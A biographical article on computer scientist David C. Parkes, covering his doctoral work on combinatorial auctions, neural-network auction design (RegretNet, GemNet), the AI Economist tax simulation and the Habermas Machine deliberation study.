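# David C. Parkes: career in computational mechanism design and Harvard leadership

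## Oxford, Pennsylvania and the doctoral work on combinatorial auctions

David C. Parkes (born 1973) is a British-American computer scientist whose work combines economics and artificial intelligence. He joined the Harvard faculty in 2001 and became dean of its engineering school, the John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), in October 2023. He is the first computer scientist to lead the school, according to the Harvard Gazette in *Parkes named dean of John A. Paulson School of Engineering* (2023). He has pursued one question, how to get a good joint result from self-interested participants, by writing mathematical proofs, using neural networks to find auction designs, and advising companies such as the auction firm CombineNet.

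### Education and first posts

According to his résumé (Parkes, 2026), Parkes studied engineering and computing science at Lincoln College, Oxford, on a Lord Crewe Scholarship, and took a first-class MEng in 1995. That year he won a Thouron Award to study at the University of Pennsylvania. He started there as a master's student and stayed for a doctorate in computer and information science, which he completed under Lyle Ungar in 2001.

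He spent the summer of 1997 at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and the summer of 2000 at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. In June 2000 IBM's Institute for Advanced Commerce gave him its prize for the best dissertation proposal in electronic commerce, and he held an IBM graduate fellowship for the final year of his doctorate. In the spring of 2001 he was also a lecturer at the Wharton School, Pennsylvania's business school, where he helped teach a required first-year course on computers in decision analysis to 360 students. In a profile for Harvard's Lowell House, Parkes calls himself "a computer scientist and part economist", a description that also fits his thesis.

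### Selling packages: the VCG mechanism

The thesis is in mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of an auction, vote or market so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. It is about combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on packages of items as well as single items. Packages matter when items are worth more together. For example, an airline has little use for a take-off slot without a matching landing slot. Parkes's later book chapter, *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, mentions airport slots and the floor space of a new condominium building as uses for these auctions.

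In a small example, a seller offers two items, A and B, to three bidders. Bidder 1 wants only A and values it at 6. Bidder 2 wants only B and values it at 5. Bidder 3 wants only the pair and values it at 8. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 11, compared with 8 if bidder 3 gets both. The difficulty is that the seller doesn't know these values, and the bidders have good reason to understate them.

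The classic answer is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each bidder submits a sealed list of values, the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total value, and each winner pays the loss its presence imposes on the others. That loss is the highest total value the others could have had without the winner, minus the total they get with the winner there.

- Without bidder 1, the best the others can do is 8 (the pair goes to bidder 3). With bidder 1 present they get 5 (bidder 2's item). Bidder 1 pays 8 − 5 = 3.
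- Without bidder 2, the best the others can do is again 8. With bidder 2 present they get 6. Bidder 2 pays 8 − 6 = 2.

These payments make the auction strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. Bidder 1's own report isn't used in calculating its price, 8 − 5, so bidder 1 would still pay 3 for A if it claimed a value of 4 or 20. If it claimed less than 3, bidder 3 would win and bidder 1 would forgo a profit of 3.

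The seller, though, collects only 3 + 2 = 5, while bidder 3 would have paid up to 8. This is a defect for a seller who cares about revenue, but it is hard to avoid. *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002) cites a result that VCG brings the seller the most revenue among auctions that are efficient (they always find the most valuable allocation), strategy-proof and worth joining voluntarily. The thesis's second chapter, *Classic Mechanism Design*, draws a further consequence from the economics literature. VCG is one of the Groves mechanisms, which are the only mechanisms that are both efficient and strategy-proof when bidders may have any values at all. Any auction with those two properties, however many rounds it takes, must therefore end in an outcome that a Groves mechanism would produce, and Parkes made such an outcome his target.

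### What VCG costs to run

Economists had mostly left computation out of mechanism design. Computational mechanism design, then a new field, also considers how much work it takes to compute outcomes and to learn what participants want. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism does badly on both.

Choosing the winning packages is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. VCG also requires the auctioneer to solve the problem once with all the bidders and again without each winner, which took three calculations even in the toy example. Parkes pointed out in *An Iterative Generalized Vickrey Auction* that settling for approximate answers can destroy the incentive to bid truthfully.

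The burden on bidders had received much less attention, and Parkes made it his main concern. With 20 items there are 1,048,575 possible packages, and a VCG bidder must put a value on every one. Even one package can be hard to value. In Parkes's example, a delivery company bids for parcels, and the value of a batch depends on the cheapest route for the vans. Finding that route is an NP-hard problem, which the company would have to solve again for each batch.

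Most of that effort is wasted. Suppose three bidders value a single item at 16, 10 and 4. Under VCG the first bidder wins and pays 10. The auctioneer needs to know that the second value is exactly 10, but only that the first is at least 10 and the third at most 10. Finding out what participants want by asking them as little as possible is called preference elicitation. An ordinary auction with rising prices does this, since a bidder only has to decide whether the item is still worth the current price. Parkes set out to do the same for packages of items.

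### iBundle, round by round

In his thesis, *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions: Achieving Economic and Computational Efficiency* (2001), Parkes split the task into two parts. He first designed an auction that finds the best allocation if bidders respond straightforwardly to prices, and then changed the payments so that straightforward bidding is in the bidders' interest. The first part is iBundle, which he had introduced in *iBundle* (1999), a paper for a conference on electronic commerce. One version of the auction has separate prices for each bidder.

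1. The auctioneer quotes every bidder an ask price for each package. All prices start at zero.
2. Each bidder bids for the package that gives the largest surplus, meaning value minus price. If several tie, the bidder names them all as alternatives ("this one or that one, but not both").
3. The auctioneer selects the compatible bids that bring in the most revenue. This is the provisional allocation, and its winners must repeat their bids in the next round.
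4. For each bidder who got nothing, the auctioneer raises the prices of the packages that this bidder asked for to one fixed increment above the bids. A package must never cost less than a smaller package inside it.
5. The auction stops when everyone who is still bidding wins something, or when all bidders repeat their bids from the round before.

Step 3 is still NP-hard and now recurs every round, but it covers only the packages that bidders have asked for, which may be a tiny part of the million. In *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, a 2000 conference paper that shares its main title with the thesis, Parkes and Ungar reported performance gains of orders of magnitude over VCG.

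Now put the three bidders through it, with an increment of 1 and ties going to bidders 1 and 2. For the first rounds the lead passes back and forth at low prices. The end looks like this:

| Round | Bidder 1 bids for A | Bidder 2 bids for B | Bidder 3 bids for the pair | Provisional winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Bidder 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
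| 11 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Bidder 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 7 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Bidders 1 and 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | out (price is 9) | Bidders 1 and 2; stop |

The right bidders win, and between them they pay 8. (If ties went to bidder 3 instead, steps this coarse would leave the winners at 5 each. With small increments the total settles near 8 either way.)

The auctioneer can be sure that the allocation is the best one without having seen the values. The argument comes from linear programming, the mathematics of optimising under linear constraints, where each problem of choosing quantities has a twin problem of choosing prices. At the closing prices of 4, 4 and 8, bidder 1 keeps a surplus of 6 − 4 = 2, bidder 2 keeps 5 − 4 = 1, bidder 3 could get 0, and the seller takes 8, for a total of 11. The value of any allocation is the bidders' surplus plus the seller's revenue, and at these prices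 no bidder can get a larger surplus and the seller can't get more revenue. So no allocation can be worth more than 11, and this one is worth exactly that. Economists call this state a competitive equilibrium. The auctioneer never sees the surpluses, but it only needs to know that each bidder is getting a package it asked for at the current prices and that revenue is at its maximum.

With a finite increment the guarantee is slightly looser, and the final allocation falls short of the best possible value by at most three times the increment, multiplied by the number of items or of bidders, whichever is smaller. For two items and an increment of 0.01, that is 0.06. The guarantee assumes what Parkes calls myopic best response. In every round, bidders bid for the largest surplus at current prices and ignore how their bids will affect later prices. They don't need exact values to do this, only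 upper and lower bounds tight enough to show which package gives the largest surplus.

Separate prices for every package and every bidder make the Parkes and Ungar auction complex. Blumrosen and Nisan later proved that ascending auctions that lack either package prices or personalised prices can't reach the efficient allocation for bidders in general. They named the Parkes and Ungar design among those whose added complexity this result justifies.

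### From closing prices to truthful bidding

The winners pay 8 in total, 3 more than under VCG, which undermines the assumption that they will bid straightforwardly. iBundle lets a bidder stay in with a bid one increment below the ask price, so bidder 1 can hold at 3 while bidder 2, who doesn't want to lose B, climbs to 5. Together they still match bidder 3's 8, and bidder 1 gets A for 3 instead of 4. Bidder 2 can likewise stop at 2 and leave bidder 1 to climb to 6. If both try this at once, their bids total only 5, so bidder 3 wins the pair with a slightly higher bid, and the allocation is worth 8 instead of 11. This free-riding is why straightforward bidding isn't an equilibrium in plain iBundle.

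VCG payments remove the incentive to manipulate bids. As long as bidder 2 goes up to 5 and bidder 3 to 8, bidder 1 can't win A for less than 3. VCG would charge exactly 3, so bidder 1 can't get a lower price by manipulating its bids.

But the auctioneer can't reach the VCG payments by stopping the price rises earlier. At 3 for A and 2 for B, bidder 3 would offer 6 for the pair and the bidding would start again. No equilibrium prices exist at which both winners pay their VCG amounts. Parkes and Ungar show that this happens whenever at least two winners are each indispensable, meaning that without that winner it would be best to give everything to the losing bidders. Earlier ascending auctions had reached VCG payments only for restricted kinds of preferences. Parkes instead let the auction close at equilibrium prices and then gave the winners discounts, so that nobody pays their final bid.

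The auctioneer needs more information than iBundle collects to compute the discounts. Bidder 1's VCG payment is 8 − 5, where 5 is bidder 2's value, but bidder 2 has only shown a willingness to pay 4 when iBundle stops. The extended auction, iBundle Extend & Adjust, therefore adds a second phase. Parkes describes an experimental version of this auction in detail, and it works as follows on the running example.

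The auctioneer records the final allocation and keeps the auction open without telling the bidders that a new phase has begun. A simulated bidder with a huge value for the pair replaces bidder 3, so bidders 1 and 2 have to keep raising their bids. Bidder 2 drops out after bidding 5, which is 1 more than its earlier bid of 4, and the auctioneer credits that 1 to bidder 1. A second simulated bidder then replaces bidder 2, bidder 1 continues to its limit of 6, and the auctioneer credits the rise of 2 to bidder 2. The final payments are 4 − 1 = 3 for bidder 1 and 4 − 2 = 2 for bidder 2, the same as under VCG. A bidder's extra bids never raise its own payment, because they only count toward the other winner's discount.

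When he wrote that paper, Parkes could prove only for special cases, such as when each bidder wants a single item, that the payments are correct. For the general case he had a conjecture and simulations, the largest with 20 bidders and 50 items. In all of them the payments approached the VCG payments as the increment shrank. The auction reduced the information bidders revealed by less than the argument for iterative auctions might suggest. On one group of test problems, with the increment small enough to find the best allocation 95% of the time, bidders had revealed 77% of their valuation information, by Parkes's measure, by the end of the first phase, which took 149 rounds on average. By the end of the second phase, which took another 18 rounds on average, they had revealed 83%.

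In the 2002 paper, Parkes and Ungar give the general proof that the auctioneer can compute VCG payments from closing prices if and only if those prices are in equilibrium both for the full set of bidders and for each smaller auction with one bidder removed. Prices of 4, 4 and 8 fail this test because, without bidder 1, the seller prefers to sell to bidder 3 for 8, while bidder 2 still wants B at 4 and can't have it. The second phase ends at prices of 6, 5 and 8, which meet the condition.

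The result is a little weaker than strategy-proofness. Straightforward bidding is each bidder's best course provided that the others also bid straightforwardly, whatever their values are. In a sealed-bid VCG auction, truthful bidding is best whatever the others do. In an auction with rounds, bidders can watch one another and adapt what they claim to want. Parkes proposed to limit this by having software agents bid on their behalf and check that their claims stay consistent. He conceded that a bidder could still choose among consistent sets of claims as the auction unfolds. The theory also assumes that bidders know, or can work out, what a package is worth to them without learning anything from rival bids. That is plausible for a delivery company costing its own routes, but much less so for buyers who are all guessing at the same resale price.

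The March 2002 draft with the general proof lists Parkes's address as Harvard, where he had become an assistant professor of computer science in July 2001.

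## The Harvard research group and auctions designed by neural networks

### Posts, teaching and EconCS

Parkes went from assistant professor to tenure in seven years. He became John L. Loeb Associate Professor of the Natural Sciences in 2005 and Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science, with tenure, in 2008. He later moved to the George F. Colony professorship, the endowed chair he still holds. In 2012 Harvard also named him a Harvard College Professor, which Harvard SEAS's *Office of the Dean* describes as a five-year appointment for exemplary teaching. He was a visiting professor at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, in the autumn of 2008, and spent two terms of 2012 at Christ's College, Cambridge.

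At Harvard he founded the Economics and Computer Science research group, EconCS, which does both theory and experiments. His Harvard SEAS faculty page, *David C. Parkes*, lists interests from auction design to fairness in machine learning. One recent paper listed there applies language models to preference elicitation, the problem of his thesis. His courses include CS 136, "Economics and Computation", and others on machine learning and on multi-agent systems, in which several human or artificial decision-makers affect one another's results.

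Some of his Harvard work studies auctions in which bidders come and go, so a bidder can lie about when it arrived as well as about what it would pay. Suppose a seller has one ticket today and one tomorrow, and each day the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Ann is there on both days and values a ticket at 10. Bob is there only today and values one at 8, and Cat is there only tomorrow and values one at 3. If Ann bids today, she pays 8. If she hides until tomorrow, she pays 3, so she gains 5 without misstating her value. The seller can remove that gain by charging each winner the lowest bid that would have won a ticket on any day of the winner's stay. Ann then pays 3 even if she takes today's ticket, but the seller can't calculate her price until tomorrow's bids are in.

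### The problem after Myerson

In his thesis, Parkes had looked for auctions that give items to the people who value them most. Many sellers would rather maximize revenue, and VCG can leave them with little. In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson derived the strategy-proof auction with the highest expected revenue for a single item, given the probability distribution of each bidder's value. For one bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller offers the item at a price of 1/2, which brings in 1/4 on average.

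A second item makes the problem much harder, even with only one bidder. Suppose the bidder's values for A and B are independent, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the pair is worth their sum. Selling each item separately at 1/2 brings in 0.5 on average. Selling only the pair, at about 0.82, brings in 0.544. Manelli and Vincent showed in 2006 that the best approach is to offer either item at 2/3 or both for about 0.86, which brings in about 0.55.

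Nobody has found the exact answer with a second bidder. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) could cite only one exact solution with several bidders and several items. Andrew Yao derived it in 2017 for two items, where each bidder has only two possible values for each item.

In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed letting a computer search for an auction's rules, which they called automated mechanism design. They wrote the auction as a linear program with separate variables for every combination of values the bidders might have. These programs quickly become very large. One with two bidders, three items and five possible values per item had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve.

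### RegretNet: an auction as a neural network

That timing comes from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), which replaced the table of cases with a neural network called RegretNet. Parkes wrote the paper with Paul Dütting of the London School of Economics and with Zhe Feng, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Sai Srivatsa Ravindranath of Harvard. They posted a first version in June 2017.

In the basic version, the inputs are the bids, one number for each bidder and item. One part of the network turns them into the probability that each bidder gets each item. Its last layer scales these probabilities so that they add up to at most 1 for each item, which allows an item to stay unsold. The other part sets each bidder's payment as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the expected value of what the bidder gets, calculated from its bids. For example, if a bidder bids 0.6 for item A and 0.4 for item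 B, and gets A for certain and B with probability one half, the expected value is 0.8. If the fraction is 0.7, the bidder pays 0.56. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than its expected value.

Nothing in this structure makes truthful bidding worthwhile. The network could learn to charge every bidder its full bid, and revenue would look splendid for as long as the bidders stayed honest. Training therefore has to control regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. For bidder i, whose true values are vᵢ, the expected regret is

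regretᵢ = E[ (bidder i's utility from its best possible report) − (its utility from reporting vᵢ) ],

where utility is the true value of what the bidder gets minus the payment, the other bidders' reports stay fixed, and E is the average over the distribution of values. The training problem is then

maximise E[ total payments ] subject to regretᵢ = 0 for every bidder i.

Dütting and colleagues enforce the constraint with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns a constraint into a penalty and keeps raising it.

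1. Take a batch of 128 cases from 640,000 random draws of the bidders' values.
2. Hold the network fixed and search for each bidder's best lie. The search starts from some false report and adjusts it 25 times in the direction that raises the bidder's utility.
3. Adjust the network to reduce −revenue + Σ λᵢ·regretᵢ + (ρ/2)·(Σ regretᵢ)². Here λᵢ is the current penalty rate on bidder i's regret, and ρ sets the weight of the squared term.
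4. After every 100 batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times the regret that remains.

Early in training, the penalty is small, so training mostly increases revenue. The penalty weight λᵢ keeps rising as long as bidder i can still gain by lying, so later rounds mostly remove regret. The method can settle on an auction that is not optimal, so Dütting and colleagues tested it on five single-bidder problems with known solutions.

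| One bidder, two items | Optimal revenue | RegretNet's revenue | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values add up; each from 0 to 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 | below 0.001 |
| Values add up; one from 4 to 16, the other from 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 | below 0.001 |
| Values add up; drawn together from a triangle | 0.388 | 0.392 | below 0.001 |
| Bidder wants only one item; values from 0 to 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 | below 0.001 |
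| Bidder wants only one item; values from 2 to 3 | 2.137 | 2.137 | below 0.001 |

The learned rules also resembled the optimal ones, with nearly the same boundaries between the values at which the bidder gets one item, both or neither. For two bidders and two items, with values from 0 to 1, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier computational method. On the problem that took the linear program 69 hours, RegretNet took about nine hours and ended with much lower regret. It also produced an auction for five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours.

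In two rows of the table, RegretNet's revenue exceeds the maximum possible for a strategy-proof auction. In one, it earned 0.554, above the maximum of 0.550. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small regret that remained.

### Why low regret isn't enough

A measured regret below 0.001 could still hide large gains from lying in a few rare cases, because it is an average over 10,000 test cases. *Automated Mechanism Design* (2025), a survey Parkes co-wrote with Curry, Fan and colleagues, makes this point and adds that even a small incentive to lie may shift bids by much more than its size suggests. The revenue figures would then change too, because they assume truthful bids.

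The measurement also depends on a search for profitable lies, which can miss the best one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these searches overlook. Its method finds the best lie about each item separately, then uses those lies as starting points for a search over all the items together. With three bidders and ten items, it put RegretNet's regret at 0.00162, the same as the original test, which tries 1,000 random starting points. With five bidders, the estimate rose from 0.00472 to 0.00525. The estimate for RegretFormer, a later network from another group, rose far more, from 0.005 to 0.366 in the three-bidder case. RegretNet's figures therefore hold up fairly well, but a low figure from a weak search is poor evidence that regret is low.

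Small violations of strategy-proofness can still make an auction look better than it is. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, an October 2026 paper on bidders whose values are related, includes a comparison with a version of RegretNet that is exactly strategy-proof. Some hand-designed auctions earned more than this version.

### GemNet: menus that never conflict

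*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) builds truthfulness into the auction's structure instead of penalising regret. Each bidder gets a menu of packages with prices, produced by a network that takes only the other bidders' bids as input. The auction then gives the bidder the entry that is best according to its own bid. A bidder can't improve its menu by lying, and could only end up with a worse choice from it. VCG works the same way. In the example of items A and B, bidder 1 could have A for 3 whatever it bid. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that every strategy-proof auction has an equivalent menu form, so using menus doesn't rule out the best auction.

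Dütting and colleagues had already used learned menus for a single bidder. But with several bidders, two of them may pick the same item. Reducing their shares afterwards would restore the incentive to lie, because a bidder's own bid affects its rival's menu, which affects what the rival chooses and therefore how much the auction would reduce their shares.

During training, GemNet penalises overlapping choices, which makes conflicts rare. After training, an optimisation program adjusts the prices to remove those that remain. Suppose bidder 1 picks item A, while bidder 2 values A at 2 and B at 6. Bidder 2's menu offers both items for 5, a surplus of 3, or B alone for 4, a surplus of 2. Bidder 2 would take both, so the auction would sell A twice. Raising the price of the pair to 6.10 cuts its surplus to 1.90, so bidder 2 takes B alone.

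Bidder 2's prices may depend only on what bidder 1 bids, so the program has to find prices that avoid a conflict for every bid bidder 2 might make. It checks a grid of possible values and requires the best choice at each grid point to win by a safety margin. Wang and colleagues also limit how fast the network's menus can change from one grid point to the next. With a large enough margin, they could prove that no conflict occurs between the points either. A solution always exists, because in the worst case the prices rise until the bidder prefers to buy nothing.

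For two bidders and two items, the plain version of this step requires 10,000 programs that take an average of 2.7 hours each. Wang and colleagues cut this to 3,527 programs of about a second each by skipping menus that have no conflicts and using other shortcuts.

Requiring exact truthfulness lowers reported revenue somewhat. With two bidders, five items and values from 0 to 1, GemNet earned 2.31, compared with 2.28 for the best previous learning method that was exactly strategy-proof, 2.08 for separate Myerson auctions for each item, and 1.67 for VCG. Reported revenue for the approximate methods reached 2.44, but that figure assumes bidders do not exploit the approximation.

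The case Yao solved is a cleaner test. When two bidders value each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 7 otherwise, the optimal revenue is 12.74. GemNet earned 12.71 before the price adjustment and 12.74 after it. RegretNet's reported revenue was 12.81, which is above the optimum, with a regret of about 0.01. Wang and colleagues tried seven versions of the case, and GemNet matched Yao's optimum in six and fell short by 0.001 in the other. The 2024 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation named the GemNet paper the exemplary paper of its AI track.

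### How close to the best, and how close to use

The best strategy-proof auction is unknown, but it must earn at least as much revenue as GemNet's. In 2025, Curry and colleagues, who include all three of GemNet's creators, called GemNet the state of the art. They noted that researchers still had to prove an auction optimal by hand, one case at a time, and asked for an algorithm to do it.

In June 2026 Jiang and colleagues presented an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on an auction's revenue. Their argument is related to the one for iBundle, where the closing prices proved that no other allocation could be worth more. Here the "prices" belong to the rules against lying, one for each false report a bidder might make. Any set of these prices gives an upper limit on revenue, provided they balance like water in a network of pipes, with as much leaving each point as enters it. Even a slight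 imbalance makes the limit invalid, so Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to set only how the flow divides at each point, and calculate the amounts from that, so the flows always balance. Training then lowers the limit as far as possible.

For two items, the ceiling lies within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue with two bidders and within 3.7% with three, so the unknown optimal auctions can't earn much more than GemNet's do. RegretNet's reported revenue can exceed the ceiling, which confirms that its violations inflate that revenue. These auctions are small, though, and the proof covers only values spread evenly over a range. For other distributions, the calculation is only guaranteed to approach a valid ceiling as the grid gets finer.

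Practical use is further off. As far as Curry and colleagues knew, nobody had yet run an important auction with a very general method of this kind. Most such methods need hundreds of thousands of samples of bidders' values, which a real seller may not have. GemNet also covers only bidders who want a single item or who value a package at the sum of its items' values. That excludes packages worth more than their parts, the subject of Parkes's thesis. *BundleFlow* (2025) extends learned menus to such packages, with up to 150 items but only one bidder. With 50 items or more, it earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much revenue as simpler menus.

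So far, the approach has been more useful as a source of ideas for theorists. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes, 2026) applies it to a seller of information, such as a data broker, who recommends an action to each buyer. A buyer can misstate what it already believes, ignore the recommendation, or do both. The networks reproduced the known solutions almost exactly. In one setting with several buyers and no existing theory, the three researchers used the learned design to conjecture the form of the optimum, then proved it. A neural network can help in this way without being exactly right, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

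### Honours

Parkes has received two awards for early-career researchers: the US National Science Foundation's CAREER award, which supports junior faculty who combine research and teaching, and a Sloan Research Fellowship, which he held from 2005 to 2007. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected him a Fellow in 2014. In 2017 he won the Autonomous Agents Research Award, which the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives for influential work on software agents. The ACM made him a Fellow in 2018. The Harvard Crimson also lists him as a Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

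Harvard has given Parkes the Roslyn Abramson Award for his teaching and the Capers and Marion McDonald Award for his mentoring. According to Harvard SEAS, Harvard College has twice voted him one of its favourite professors.

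## Work with companies and AI laboratories, and published views on AI

### Companies, DeepMind and patents

Parkes began advising companies in 2001.

| Organisation | Role | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CombineNet, Pittsburgh | Technical adviser | 2001–2010 |
| Nanigans, Boston | Scientific adviser | 2011–2017 |
| Nift Networks, Boston | Acting chief scientist, later chief scientist | From 2014 |
| Google DeepMind, London | Senior research scientist | 2022–23 sabbatical |

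He kept the Nift post after becoming dean. *David Parkes, Ph.D*, an undated data.org biography published after that appointment, lists him as the company's co-founder and current chief scientist, but it doesn't show whether he still holds the post in late 2026.

In 2023 the Harvard Gazette credited Parkes as inventor or co-inventor on 17 patents. Patent Leaderboard, a website that tallies patents, lists 16 and attributes eight of them to CombineNet. His co-inventors on a 2014 patent for software that handles complex contracts include Tuomas Sandholm, one of the originators of automated mechanism design.

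### The AI Economist

Parkes has also studied income tax with researchers from the software company Salesforce. Setting a tax is a mechanism design problem because a government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, and people may work less if they are taxed more. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), which Parkes co-wrote, describes a small simulated economy in which the workers and the planner that sets their taxes learn at the same time.

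Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, and trade them with one another for coins. A worker can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action requires labour. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year it shares the revenue equally among the workers. It can observe incomes, possessions and market prices, but not skill.

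Both sides use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. A worker's reward is the increase in its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins, L is its total labour so far, and η is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. The planner's reward is the increase in social welfare. In one version, welfare is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total income of all workers, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

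Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. Productivity is 100 and equality is 0.4, so the score is 40. If a tax leaves them with 15, 15, 15 and 45, productivity falls to 90 but equality rises to 0.67, and the score is 60. A planner with this goal will accept lower productivity if equality rises enough.

Learning on both sides at once is unstable, since the best tax depends on how people work and the best way to work depends on the tax. Workers who face heavy taxes before they have learned to earn may simply learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training:

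1. The workers start without labour costs, which then rise gradually.
2. Taxes come in gradually too, at highly random rates, so that the workers learn to cope with many different schedules.
3. The planner starts to improve its rates only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve at all.

They first tested the method on a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each make one choice, how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax in such a case, and the planner arrived at almost the same rates.

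In the trading economy, they compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, rates adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, and Saez's formula. On equality times productivity, the planner scored more than 12% higher than the Saez tax with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. On a second measure, which adds up workers' utilities and gives more weight to those with less money, the gains were about 8% and 2%. The untaxed economy was always the most productive and the least equal, so the planner did better by balancing equality and productivity. The planner had the highest average score in all six versions of the economy, although in one its lead over the US rates on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

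Saez's formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers, who sold those materials, earned less. The formula also requires a figure for how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A standard estimate from the simulated data was about 0.87, but the formula worked best at about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing value in the comparison, so a bad estimate can't explain the planner's lead.

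The workers also learned to lower their taxes by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low brackets, but the planner still came out ahead. Unlike many real taxpayers, however, these workers could not hide income or move abroad. They also pursued only their own utility, whereas real people make mistakes and care about fairness. Zheng and colleagues roughly matched the spread of incomes to that of the United States in 2018 but otherwise didn't base the model on real data, and they warned against applying its conclusions to the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a related study that used the AI Economist, likewise rejects any use of its learned policies in actual policymaking.

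*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on which measure of welfare the planner pursues and on people responding only in the ways the model includes. Better computation can't remove the first condition, because how much productivity to give up for equality is a political choice. Only evidence about real people can settle whether the second condition holds.

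### Finding common ground at DeepMind

Parkes later worked with DeepMind researchers on a study of whether AI can help people with opposing views to agree. He is one of its twelve authors. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of public debate. The system works with small groups, typically of five.

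1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule turns those predictions into a winner. The system repeats this to produce a set of statements.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
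5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The members rank them, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

The choice of voting rule matters because a language model can easily produce several versions of the same statement. Suppose three of five members favour one position, and the system drafts three nearly identical versions of it. In a simple vote, each version could get one vote, and a rival statement would win with two. Tessler and colleagues used a rule under which near-copies don't split the vote.

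The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and were promised a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

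The lead is clear but modest, and the human mediators were newly trained for the task. The comparison also covers only first drafts, because the human mediators had no round of criticism and revision. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

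The criticism round helped. In three further sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

Members' own positions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

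Unlike the auctions in Parkes's thesis, the procedure isn't designed to make honesty each participant's best strategy. A participant could exaggerate an opinion or a criticism to pull the statement in one direction. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants must be willing to contribute in good faith. Paid volunteers with little at stake may well do so, but campaigners in a real dispute would have more reason to exaggerate.

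Published criticism has focused on the purpose of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The objection has merit because members of these groups dealt with the machine in private, and preferring one text over another doesn't show that they came to understand each other. It would matter less if an assembly used the system to prepare for a discussion in person. Researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*.

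### The case for deep mechanism design

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review Parkes co-authored in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes a general case for designing social and economic rules with neural networks. It starts by noting that theory gives the best rules only for simple cases, as it does for auctions. Traditional computer simulations can handle more complicated settings, but researchers have to choose by hand which rules to try. Neural networks can search a far larger range of rules, as they do in learned auctions and in the AI Economist.

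In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of simulated people. They note that the planner in the original AI Economist study set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% on lower incomes, which they think few governments would accept. They therefore favour training the designer on how people actually behave and what they say they want.

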